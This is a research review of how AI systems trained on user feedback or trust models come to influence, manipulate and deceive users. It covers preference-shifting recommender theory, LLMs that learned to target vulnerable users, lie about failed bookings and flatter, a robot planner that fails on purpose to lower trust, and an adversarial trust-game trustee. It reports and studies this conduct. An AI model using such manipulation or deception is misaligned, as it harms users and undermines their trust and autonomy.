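The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the system plans for. The first act of influence gives a reward of −100, and each later one gives 100. Over two steps, influencing Bob gives a total reward of 0, while leaving him alone gives 20. The totals are 100 and 30 over three steps, and 800 and 100 over ten. The best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to influence Bob at every step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks implicitly pursue this objective, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

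The same numbers can describe a companion app. Suppose a widower installs one for reminders and a little conversation. The app can reply plainly, or it can tell him that it missed him and ask him to stay. At first he finds such messages off-putting and scores them −100. After he becomes attached, he looks forward to them and scores them 100, while a plain reply now feels like a rejection. An app that plans three or more steps ahead will make him attached and keep him that way. Attachment is not part of its reward, but it is the quickest route to high scores. If the relationship has no fixed end and the app discounts later rewards, making him attached earns more reward overall whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.55.

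The result depends on the numbers. If the attached widower scored the affectionate messages at 10, the app would never make up its initial loss in score. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states, where the system's influence is certain to work and the user can't change back. If the average long-run score after influence is higher than the best average without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. So the theory predicts an incentive to create attachment when attached users are reliably easier to please than unattached ones, which is an empirical question about people.

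### Judging by the user's first wishes

An obvious response is to score every step by what the user wanted at the start:

$$U_{IR} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This "initial reward" protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, because the best policy is then to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back by chance, the system would push him into conspiracy theories again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Recording his preferences again later may not help, because a user who is locked in may ask for more of the same. A companion app that learned the widower's preferences after six months of use would have this problem, because it would treat his attachment as the standard to preserve.

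A system that optimizes initial reward may still change the user's state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life. The system encourages him to write and does well by the standard of his earlier self, but once he is a poet he scores every step −10.

### The same mathematics for welcome and unwelcome change

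In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but once the system has influenced him, he wants it always to show them, so no policy is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues call a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state the user could reach.

They then tell a second story with identical numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she scores nudges 100 and wishes the trainer had nudged her all along. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would be glad for Diana, but any rule that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and scores must treat the two cases alike. One could also retell the widower's story so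 that he resists conversation at first and is later grateful that the app drew him out of isolation. We would need facts beyond his scores to tell the two versions apart, such as whether he now sees his friends more or less often.

Under real-time reward, Bob spends one bad step and many good ones, which a defender could take to mean that he is better off. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the scores of different selves can be put on one scale and added up, which philosophers and economists dispute. It also assumes that the scores are accurate, even though they come from imperfect feedback.

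### Shorter planning horizons

If influencing users increases total reward only over three or more steps, a developer might train the system to maximize reward over fewer steps. This removes some incentives to influence users. A system trained to maximize reward over two steps can't learn a plan that needs ten, and it won't choose influence that lowers reward at first and takes more than two steps to make up the loss.

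Other kinds of influence benefit the system immediately and do their damage later. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline wins a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. A system with a short planning horizon chooses clickbait because the loss of trust comes after the period it plans for. A longer horizon corrects this by giving the system a reason to preserve trust, but it also gives the system a reason to build up trust for later use, so no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

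### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an aligned system should maximise. Several rely on a baseline, which is how the user's cognitive state would have changed if the system had never acted. It is unclear what inaction means for a chatbot. It could be silence, a plain reply, or the user never having installed the app.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
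|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Always influence | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to every step | Always influence | Ignores all her earlier judgements |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Leave him alone if he starts natural, otherwise influence | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person she would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Rules out improving on the natural course, and can still permit harm |
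| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, provided the system leaves the natural course unchanged | Leave him alone | May allow the system to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, with no thought for later steps | Depends on his current state | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one state which the designer picks as correct | Depends on the state picked | Someone has to pick it |
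| ParetoUD | Every reachable state's, none of which may prefer inaction | Leave him alone | Inaction may be the only option |

The last of these, the paper's own proposal, allows influence only when every version of the user would agree that it is better than doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it also rules out the influence that would get Diana off the sofa. Objectives that avoid bad influence tend to rule out good influence too, and the others require someone to decide which version of the user has authority.

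Standard preference training for language models, in which people compare finished replies, most resembles final or myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may help explain sycophancy, since the training rewards whatever persuades the rater by the time she finishes reading.

### Language models trained on simulated feedback

A few months later, a team that included two of the same researchers tested whether training produces such strategies in practice (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up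 and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
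| Booking help, with a tool that always fails | No mention of the error | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A user who went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

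Real users would not all reward encouragement to steal, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Most were independent people who gave sensible feedback. The rest rewarded harmful validation, and their profiles suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others appropriately. In this report's terms, it had learned to use signs of emotional reliance as a cue for when to give harmful encouragement.

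Even when the user profiles differed only in favourite colour, the model learned that users who liked red were vulnerable and users who liked blue were not. It learned this faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. In another version, half the users were vulnerable and the opening messages were identical, so the model could tell the groups apart only by talking to them. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others.

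The researchers then tried two ways to prevent this. Adding ordinary safety-training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Having another model veto harmful conversations before they were used for training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the lies, but the model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were little help in finding the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as it had before training.

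These experiments show that a common type of reward, combined with a few exploitable users, is enough to produce targeted manipulation. They provide less evidence about building trust or attachment, because the simulated users had fixed traits and most conversations lasted one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming", because the model exploited flaws in how users gave ratings and did not change the users in deep or lasting ways. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, where the theory predicts more influence, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than the short version. The central prediction of the DR-MDP, that a system will accept less reward now to change the user and gain more later, therefore remained untested.

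### Rewards for mood and trust

Since then, researchers have begun to use the simulated user's state as the reward itself, usually to make chatbots more supportive. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user reports an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the final score becomes the reward for the conversation. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) includes a model that scores each reply by the simulated user's discounted emotion scores over several later turns. This is close to real-time reward with a horizon longer than one turn.

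Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, add a score for the relationship. Their simulated user has a level of negative emotion $a$ and a "relational state" $t$, meaning the willingness to engage with or trust the model, both on a scale from 0 to 100. During training, each reply earns

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{-\Delta a}{100} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta t}{100}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that the reply produced. A reply that lowers distress by 10 points and raises the relationship score by 10 earns 0.1. The conversation also earns a reward for its final state. Some of the 2,222 scenarios ask the model to repair trust after its own mistake. Others, under the label "Charm", ask it to start a conversation with a stranger and build rapport. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means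 no progress and a positive score means that the user's state improved.

This formula rewards the system directly for raising trust, so the system doesn't have to discover that trust is worth raising. The formula has no term for whether the model deserves that trust. The designers limit this incentive by setting a realistic target for each scenario, and they also reward firmness under pressure. But a model could still raise $t$ either by admitting an error or by charmingly glossing over it, and any difference in reward would depend entirely on how the simulator reacted. A language model plays the user and also records her level of trust, so it supplies both the transition model and the observation model.

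Competition can also encourage misalignment. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), models become misaligned as training makes them better at winning over simulated audiences.

### Manipulation over several turns

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how existing models behave when they have something to gain, whereas these studies train models. It tested 13 models on 1,000 four-turn scenarios, on subjects such as emotional support, shopping and life planning. GPT-4o played the user and also acted as the judge, scoring each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum of 150.

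Four models had average manipulation scores above 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They were also among the five most capable of the tested models that had scores on a public leaderboard. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored significantly lower for manipulation, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

The "Dependency" strategy means prolonging the interaction or implying that the user can rely only on the AI. Its score averaged between 2 and 3 out of 10, and it appeared mainly in later turns. When Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 extra goals such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent, its Dependency score rose by 0.70. Telling it to respect the user's autonomy lowered the score by 1.41. For GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

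In every scenario, the assistant's instructions gave it a hidden objective and a list of the user's weaknesses, so the scores measure how models behave under those conditions, not how often they manipulate people unprompted. The judge was told to count even one extra empathetic sentence if the model's private reasoning showed a purpose behind it, and not to give zeros lightly. After adjustment for differences in scoring habits, its totals correlated moderately with those of human annotators (0.459). Comparisons between models are probably more reliable than any single score.

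The benchmark also reports that simulated users resisted less where manipulation was stronger. The correlation was about −0.89 across averages for each model and type of scenario, and −0.73 for Dependency alone. But the simulated user's instructions gave it a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant hit a weakness. If it followed them exactly and each chance was independent, it would waver at least once in three hits 66% to 94% of the time. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the instructions.

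### How much depends on the simulated user

Two studies of robots show how much results can depend on an assumption about people. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a robot recommends actions to a simulated human whose trust rises and falls. The study compares the assumption that people who distrust the robot ignore its advice with the assumption that they do the opposite. The robot deliberately manipulated trust only under the second assumption, where it could lower the human's trust and then recommend the reverse of the action it wanted. *ToP-ToM* (2023) found similar strategies in a simulated game of cheating when the robot's objective left out trust. Both studies propose rewarding the robot for maintaining trust.

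That remedy makes sense for a robot that gains from distrust. A chatbot is more likely to gain from trust, so the same reward would strengthen its incentive to raise trust, whether or not its advice was good. Simulation can show that a given reward creates an incentive to manipulate a given kind of user, but it can't show that real people are like that user.

Williams and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. Because their model found and targeted a small minority, the simulation doesn't have to be right about most people. But it does have to be right that some real users reliably reward harmful replies and can be identified from what they say in conversation.

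Better simulators would narrow the gap. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator to write messages that a judge model can't tell apart from a real user's, given that user's history. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains one on 636 million logged events from 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform to predict whether someone will like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next item. Researchers have also fitted a model to people's choices in a trust game and trained an adversary against it.

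All of these simulators learn from people's observable behavior. A simulator could predict every like correctly but misrepresent why people gave it, and its predictions could then fail when a chatbot behaves in ways the logs don't cover. For example, a user who liked friendly replies from a plain chatbot may be put off by one that says it misses her.

### Training on real reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* by using real people. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, on a reply. They do so for about 0.1% of messages, often in conversations about "AI bonding", recommendations or personal writing, and often as they say goodbye. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then used its predictions as one of three rewards for training a Llama model, alongside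 helpfulness and safety.

Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to stay.

In a live test, the researchers randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love Reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. In the team's own scoring, helpfulness fell slightly with the smaller weight and further with the larger one, while safety fell by a similar amount with both. When the team pushed the reward too far, the model learned the link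 between hearts and goodbyes and began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Training a chatbot on real users' approval changes its manner towards them, and they respond with more approval. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. A heart records a reaction to only one message, so the Meta experiment can't be used to determine whether users of the bubblier version trusted it more, grew attached to it or followed its advice more often. The experiment also didn't reward the model for keeping people over weeks. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention and, though rare, provide enough data at Meta's scale. They warn that retention itself can be much harder to model.

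## Built systems that estimate trust and act on it

Meta's team changed how users reacted to a chatbot without giving it an explicit model of their attitudes. Other researchers have built systems that estimate a user's trust or closeness and use the estimate to choose their actions. These systems include an animated estate agent, a robot arm, a self-driving car in a simulator and a computer player in an investment game, and most are not chatbots. Researchers tested all four with people, and each team had to decide what to count as evidence of trust.

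### REA: small talk before money

*Relational Agents* (2001), by Bickmore and Cassell, describes REA (Real Estate Agent), a life-sized animated figure on a projection screen that interviews people looking for a home. An estate agent has to find out what a client can afford, but the question is intrusive from a stranger. Bickmore and Cassell explained this with the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the favourable image of themselves that people try to keep up in company. A topic that is too personal for the relationship threatens that image.

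REA's program therefore keeps a single number, "closeness", for its relationship with the user. It combines familiarity, which depends on how much personal information the two have exchanged, with solidarity, or how like-minded they are. Each topic requires a minimum closeness, and when the next useful question needs more than the current level, the program makes small talk first. It also gives priority to remarks that stay on topic, concern things the user knows about and help with the interview.

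In a sample conversation, REA complains about the microphone, apologises for its synthetic voice and asks whether the visitor is one of the laboratory's sponsors. It then asks where the visitor would like to live and how many bedrooms they need. Before asking what the visitor can afford, it remarks that Boston has become more expensive, which raises closeness and moves the conversation towards prices. When Bickmore and Cassell gave closeness less weight, REA dropped the small talk and asked about money in its second question.

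Closeness is an early example of a latent user state, but REA has only a transition model for it and almost no observation model. After many of its small-talk remarks, the program registers that the visitor replied but not what they said. It would therefore estimate the same closeness for a bored visitor and a charmed one after the same remarks.

A human estate agent gets more than goodwill out of small talk. In *Negotiated Collusion* (2003), Cassell and Bickmore quote a real interview in which a couple mention that they have just married and are expecting a baby. The agent congratulates them, asks for the due date, and then asks whether they want the house before the baby is born. The chat has given her a deadline to work to.

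Bickmore and Cassell tested REA on 18 people, mostly students. To avoid delays and speech-recognition errors, a hidden operator controlled REA, following scripts identical to the planner's output. Some participants heard only the housing questions, while others also heard small talk. REA then showed everyone an apartment priced 50% above their stated budget and told them the price was negotiable. Afterwards, participants filled in a trust questionnaire and said what they would pay. Someone with a budget of $1,000 a month who offered $1,250 for a $1,500 apartment would have moved 50% of the way to the asking price.

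The researchers had expected small talk to raise trust, liking and the amount people would pay. It made essentially no difference to introverts' trust. Extroverts trusted the version without small talk less than introverts did, and small talk raised their trust to about the introverts' level (F = 4.5, p < 0.05 for the interaction between small talk and personality). Small talk had no significant effect on willingness to pay.

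Neither result is strong evidence. Dividing 18 people by version and personality leaves an average of four or five in each group. Bickmore and Cassell also examined several outcomes and, after watching the recordings, further divided participants into talkative and passive. With so many comparisons, one or two significant results could easily arise by chance. A study this small would also detect only a large effect on payment. Bickmore and Cassell cite an earlier experiment by Moon in which people were more likely to buy a product from a computer that told them progressively more about itself.

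Because the scripts were fixed, the experiment tested only the small talk, not the closeness score. A later study gives some reason to doubt that closeness grows with every remark. In *Rapport-Driven Virtual Agent* (2024), Baihagi, García Contreras and colleagues instructed a language model to build rapport through praise, jokes, self-disclosure and use of the person's name. Twenty Japanese graduate students talked with several versions of the agent about places they dreamed of visiting. They reported more rapport with the version that had these instructions than with one that only asked questions and acknowledged the answers. But when the conversation had no fixed length, rapport was almost unrelated to the number of turns (a correlation of 0.06), though with only 20 students the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The agent kept no running estimate of rapport, so a language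 model can build rapport without tracking it.

### A robot that learned how trust changes

Chen and colleagues used data from people to fit the transition model and the observation model for the robot arm that moved plastic bottles before a wine glass. They recruited 231 participants online and kept 222 usable records. Each participant watched videos of the arm reaching for five objects: three bottles, a can of fish and the glass. For each object, they chose whether to let the robot continue or step in, then saw the result. They also rated their trust from 1 to 7 on four questions, such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job.

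The robot infers trust from whether the person steps in and how each attempt turns out. The rule for how trust changes is

$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e\theta_t + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is trust at step $t$, and $e$ is what has just happened, such as the robot succeeding with a bottle or the person taking over the glass. $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution, or bell curve. Its average is a straight-line function of the previous trust level, and $\sigma_e$ sets how widely people vary around that average, so engineers call the model linear-Gaussian. Each type of event has its own $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$. With made-up values of 0.8 for $\alpha$ and 1.4 for $\beta$ after a success, someone whose trust was 3 would move to 3.8 on average, and someone at 6 would move to 6.2. The model treats the questionnaire answers as noisy readings of $\theta$.

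In the data, trust rose after successes and fell after failures. It stayed level or fell slightly when people intervened. People with high trust lost more trust after a failure, and people with low trust gained more after a success.

A second pair of formulas links trust to behaviour. Trust first determines the person's belief $b_j$ that the robot will succeed with object $j$, and that belief determines the probability $P$ that they leave the object to the robot:

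$$b_j = S(\gamma_j\theta + \eta_j), \qquad P = S\big(b_j r_j^{S} + (1-b_j)r_j^{F}\big)$$

The function $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The numbers $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_j$ come from the data, and $r_j^S$ and $r_j^F$ are the points for success and failure. For the glass, the expected score is $3b - 9(1-b)$, or $12b - 9$, which is positive only when $b$ is above the 75% threshold. At 75%, the model predicts that people will step in half the time. The last three columns below follow from the formulas.

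| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Chance of success needed | Left to robot if belief is 50% | Left to robot if belief is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | Any | 62% | 71% |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 67% | 27% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 75% | 5% | 86% |

A person's belief that the robot will succeed has the most effect on whether they let it move the glass, so the robot does better if it raises trust before reaching for the glass. Oddly, the formulas also imply that someone certain of the robot's success would still take over 27% of the time when it reaches for a bottle, because only one point is at stake and the model treats small differences in score as near ties.

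Since $\gamma$ and $\eta$ differ by object, a person with a given level of trust can be confident that the robot will handle the bottles but doubt that it will handle the glass. But both beliefs depend on a single trust score, so a success with a bottle, which raises that score, also affects the belief about the glass. This does no harm if the robot handles both equally well, but it would for a chatbot that is good at tax forms and poor at investments. Chen and colleagues suggest that a measure with several dimensions might represent trust more accurately.

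Including trust only slightly improved the model's fit to people's choices. The log-likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the observed data, rose from −156.40 to −153.37. The data are about 20 times as probable under the model with trust, but that model also has at least three more parameters. The Akaike information criterion, a standard correction for extra parameters, would cancel nearly all of the gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak fit of both models to large differences between people.

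They then tested the planner on new participants, 201 online and 20 in person, with a robot that always succeeded. About half of each group was assigned the trust-based planner, and the rest a "myopic" one, which did not account for changes in trust and started with the glass. The trust-based planner estimated trust without access to the questionnaire answers. Its teams scored significantly higher in both experiments. With the trust-based planner, online participants stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In-person participants never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

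This is good evidence that the order of tasks affects how much people rely on a robot, but weaker evidence that estimating each person's trust helps the robot perform better. The study did not include a robot that always began with the bottles without estimating trust, which might have done just as well.

Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two groups either. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raised trust more than later ones, so people who let the myopic robot move the glass early came to trust it much more. Their transition model has no term for time, so it can reflect the larger effect of early successes only through the lower trust that people start with.

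### Failing on purpose

Lowering a person's trust in a robot gains nothing if the robot always succeeds, so Chen and colleagues calculated what the planner would do if the robot broke the glass nine times out of ten. Letting the robot try would then lose 7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. The researchers let the planner fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so that dropping one would lose little reward.

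The planner now reached for the can first, to test how much the person trusted it. If the person stepped in, the planner estimated that trust was already low and did not need to reduce it. If the person let it continue, the planner estimated that trust was high and dropped the bottles on purpose to reduce it. By the time it then reached for the glass, the person was likely to take over.

For comparison, the researchers had the planner maximise trust instead of points. This version started with the glass because people trust the robot least at the beginning, so they would probably step in and never see it fail. If they did see it fail, they would have less trust to lose. Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the planner that maximised points averaged −1.36, while the one that maximised trust averaged −1.65. Maximising trust therefore does not always give the team the best score.

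Chen and colleagues never tested deliberate failure with people. It would work only if people believed the robot had dropped the bottles out of clumsiness. Whether it would be manipulative depends on the definition, since a staged failure would give the person a more accurate idea of how the robot would handle the glass. A chatbot that is bad at investment advice would not need to stage a failure because, unlike the robot arm, it can tell users about its weakness.

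The planner lowered trust because the person and the robot shared a score, and too much trust reduced it. A system rewarded only for acceptances, like the planner in the teacher example, would not be rewarded for lowering trust.

A later system made the driver's trust part of its goal. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), Yu, Dong and colleagues planned routes for a self-driving car in a simulator. The car had to pass three junctions in a set order without the driver's trust falling below 2 on the seven-point scale. On arrival, it also had to estimate at least a 50% chance that the driver's trust was 6 or higher. Each road had its own hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing or an oncoming truck, so the choice of route determined which hazards the driver would see the car handle.

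Twenty-one people rode along both these routes and the shortest ones, and recorded their trust with buttons on the steering wheel. On the planned routes, 85% of trips met all the conditions, compared with 77.5% on the shortest ones, a difference of about three trips in 40. Average trust was 4.60 on the planned routes and 4.39 on the shortest. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for either comparison, so the advantage may be due to chance.

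They also noticed that watching the car handle the same hazard repeatedly did not always increase trust, and that drivers whose trust stayed low for a long time found it hard to regain. The second observation is a problem for any model in which the next level of trust depends only on the current level and the latest event, because two drivers with the same level of trust may respond differently if one has been at that level for half an hour.

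Like the reward in *EIBench*, the goal also contained no condition on whether the system deserved the trust.

### Training an adversary on a trust game

The robot and the car had a variable that their designers called trust, but a system can also learn to build and exploit trust without one, as Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan found in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They used a game with two players, an investor and a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units of money and can hand any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor hands over all 20 and the trustee returns half of the resulting 60, each ends the round with 30. If the trustee keeps all 60, the investor ends the round with nothing. The amount invested therefore serves as a measure of trust.

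The researchers built an artificial trustee in four steps:

1. They had 232 people play as investors against a trustee that chose its repayments at random.
2. They fitted a recurrent neural network to these games. Such a network reads the moves one at a time, updates a short list of internal numbers and predicts the next investment. Dezfouli and colleagues' *Supplementary Information* shows that three internal numbers worked best for this game.
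3. They trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning against the first. It could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled sum. They rewarded one version for its own earnings and another for ending the game with equal earnings on both sides.
4. They tested both versions on new people, 209 for the selfish one and 155 for the fair one. After each real move, the first network updated its internal numbers and passed them to the adversary, which used them as a running estimate of the player.

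The selfish version made generous repayments in the early rounds, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned as much as 75% to encourage them. It earned significantly more than both the random trustee and the fair version (p < 0.001). The fair version also made high repayments early to encourage investment, then kept them in proportion to what people invested. It left a significantly smaller gap between the two players' earnings than the other trustees.

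The selfish version lost money on its early repayments and recovered it later by changing what the investor was willing to do. Williams and colleagues could not reliably train this kind of long-term strategy in a language model. However, the reward here was money, which has the same value whatever the investor thinks of the trustee, so the game does not test Carroll and colleagues' more specific concern that a system will change the standards by which a user judges it.

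The random trustee was also easy to beat, because it returned about half of the money on average and a trustee could earn more simply by keeping more. A fixed rule, such as returning a quarter every round, would have been a better test of whether tracking the investor helped. Investors who lost money did not necessarily reason badly, since someone whose partner has been generous for several rounds has good reason to invest more. Evidence that the adversary exploited a limit of reasoning would have to show that a better reasoner with the same information would have invested less.

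Another experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, in which people chose repeatedly between two squares, had a clearer baseline. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. It assigned rewards to the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

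The same experiment shows how much an adversary depends on its model of the user. The researchers also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and it steered that algorithm towards the target 73% of the time. It steered the network fitted to human choices only 58% of the time. The adversary trained against that network did similarly badly against the algorithm, at 55%.

People also differ in how easily such a system can steer them. *Attractor Inversion* (2026), by George, Iyer and colleagues, examined the two-square task and another of Dezfouli and colleagues' tasks, but not the trust game. They found that participants' behaviour before any manipulation predicted their susceptibility (r = −0.60), and classed 36% of participants as resistant. They propose auditing platforms by fitting the same kind of model to behaviour logs and looking for unusual changes. An operator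 with those logs could also use the model to find the most susceptible users.

### Questionnaires and choices

Chen and colleagues fitted their model to both questionnaires and choices, while Dezfouli and colleagues used only choices. People report their trust directly in questionnaires, but they may answer politely or have little insight into what they would do. Choices show what people do, but also depend on the stakes and on motives other than trust. In the trust game, for example, an investor may hand over money out of generosity or because they like to gamble.

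*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* also criticizes such games, arguing that a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs capture only a narrow part of how people decide whom to trust. A team task in *Learning to Lie* (2025) comes closer to following a chatbot's advice. People and an AI agent make a series of decisions together and allocate influence according to how much they trust each other's answers.

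People's trust ratings may have little to do with their decisions, even when the ratings respond sensibly to a partner's behavior. In *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, participants played strategic games against a computer partner. Their trust ratings varied with its strategy and trustworthiness, but it was unclear whether they used that trust when choosing their moves. Because the partner followed a simple strategy, a model of the players without a trust mechanism might have predicted their choices just as well. The researchers therefore compared their trust model with five variants. The same test would be useful for a chatbot said to track trust, since a simpler predictor might do equally well.

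*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025), by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, compares stated and behavioural measures directly, although both parties are language models. One copy of a model tried to win the trust of another copy. In some versions the two chatted for three turns each, in others the researchers supplied a friendly conversation, and in others they told the second copy that it already had a close relationship with the first. The study then measured trust in three ways:

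- **Stated trust.** The second copy answered 18 questions adapted from a scale for close relationships, including whether it had found the other dependable.
- **Investment.** It decided how much money to risk in variants of the trust game, with budgets of up to $100,000.
- **Persuasion.** It answered a contested question after the other copy had argued against its usual answer.

The persuasion test used the same argument for each question whether or not the two copies had built rapport. Every trust-building approach significantly increased persuasion. The effect on investment was less consistent. Gemini 2.0 mostly invested more, GPT-4o changed little, and DeepSeek-V3 invested less when the stakes were high. Stated faith in the partner rose substantially for GPT-4o and Gemini.

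Across the different ways of building trust, the three measures were either barely correlated or strongly negatively correlated. Combining conversation with instructions describing a trusting relationship worked best for persuasion but worst for investment. Buyl and colleagues suspect that stated trust partly reflects sycophancy, because a model may tell its partner what the partner seems to want to hear.

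These correlations compare ways of building trust, not individuals, and they come from language models, so they can't establish how human trust works. But they are evidence against using a language model's stated trust in place of a person's, as tests with simulated users, such as *EIBench*, do. The persuasion test would also work well with people, because it varies the earlier conversation while keeping the argument the same.

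*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) tests how language models respond to manipulation, using the two-option choice task and the repeated trust game from Dezfouli and colleagues' work. These tests can reveal weaknesses in the models, but they don't show whether people share them.

### What carries over to text

A chatbot could use the same equations as the robot arm, with its messages as the actions and the user's trust as the hidden state. The observation model is harder to build, because the robot saw a clear choice with known stakes at every step, while the teacher writes a great deal to the chatbot but rarely makes a choice it can see. She may move her £8,000 without mentioning it. If she writes "Thanks, that's really helpful", she may be expressing trust, being polite or trying to end the conversation.

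Recent work on estimating user states from dialogue mostly concerns states other than trust, or has no ratings from users to compare with its estimates. Luo and colleagues' system, for example, estimates engagement, but a user can be highly engaged because they distrust a chatbot and want to expose its mistakes. *EIBench* includes trust, but only that of a simulated user. Chat logs may contain signs of someone's attachment style, but that is a lasting trait, not a measure of trust in a particular system. *PhySE* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social engineering by Yu, Yang and colleagues, uses an equation to represent trust as a single number that changes with each turn of a conversation, but it does not report fitting the equation to data or checking its estimates against participants' trust ratings.

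A proper test could follow Chen and colleagues' design. People would talk to a chatbot about several subjects, rate their trust in it at intervals, and make some decisions with real stakes. A model would then estimate new participants' ratings from the text alone. It would have to do better than simple predictors such as conversation length or the user's general mood. It should also distinguish trust in the chatbot's tax advice from trust in its investment advice, and its estimates should predict who follows advice when the advice and the stakes are the same. Asking people to rate their trust may itself make them more cautious, so a comparison group should answer only at the end.

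Dezfouli and colleagues' method needs no trust ratings. A company could fit a model to records of what users do after each message, then train a chatbot against that model to increase purchases or time spent. The simulators in the previous section already predict some of this behaviour. But Dezfouli and colleagues warn that such predictions become unreliable when the adversary creates situations absent from the original data, which is partly why they kept their networks small. Their trustee could choose from five repayments, whereas a chatbot can write almost anything, so it could create situations the data doesn't cover within a few turns.

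If the method did work, it would also be hard to inspect. The trust-game network summarised each investor in three numbers, none labelled as trust, yet the adversary still learned to encourage investment and then exploit it. A chatbot could learn to do the same thing, and an auditor could search its code and training objective without finding a trust variable.

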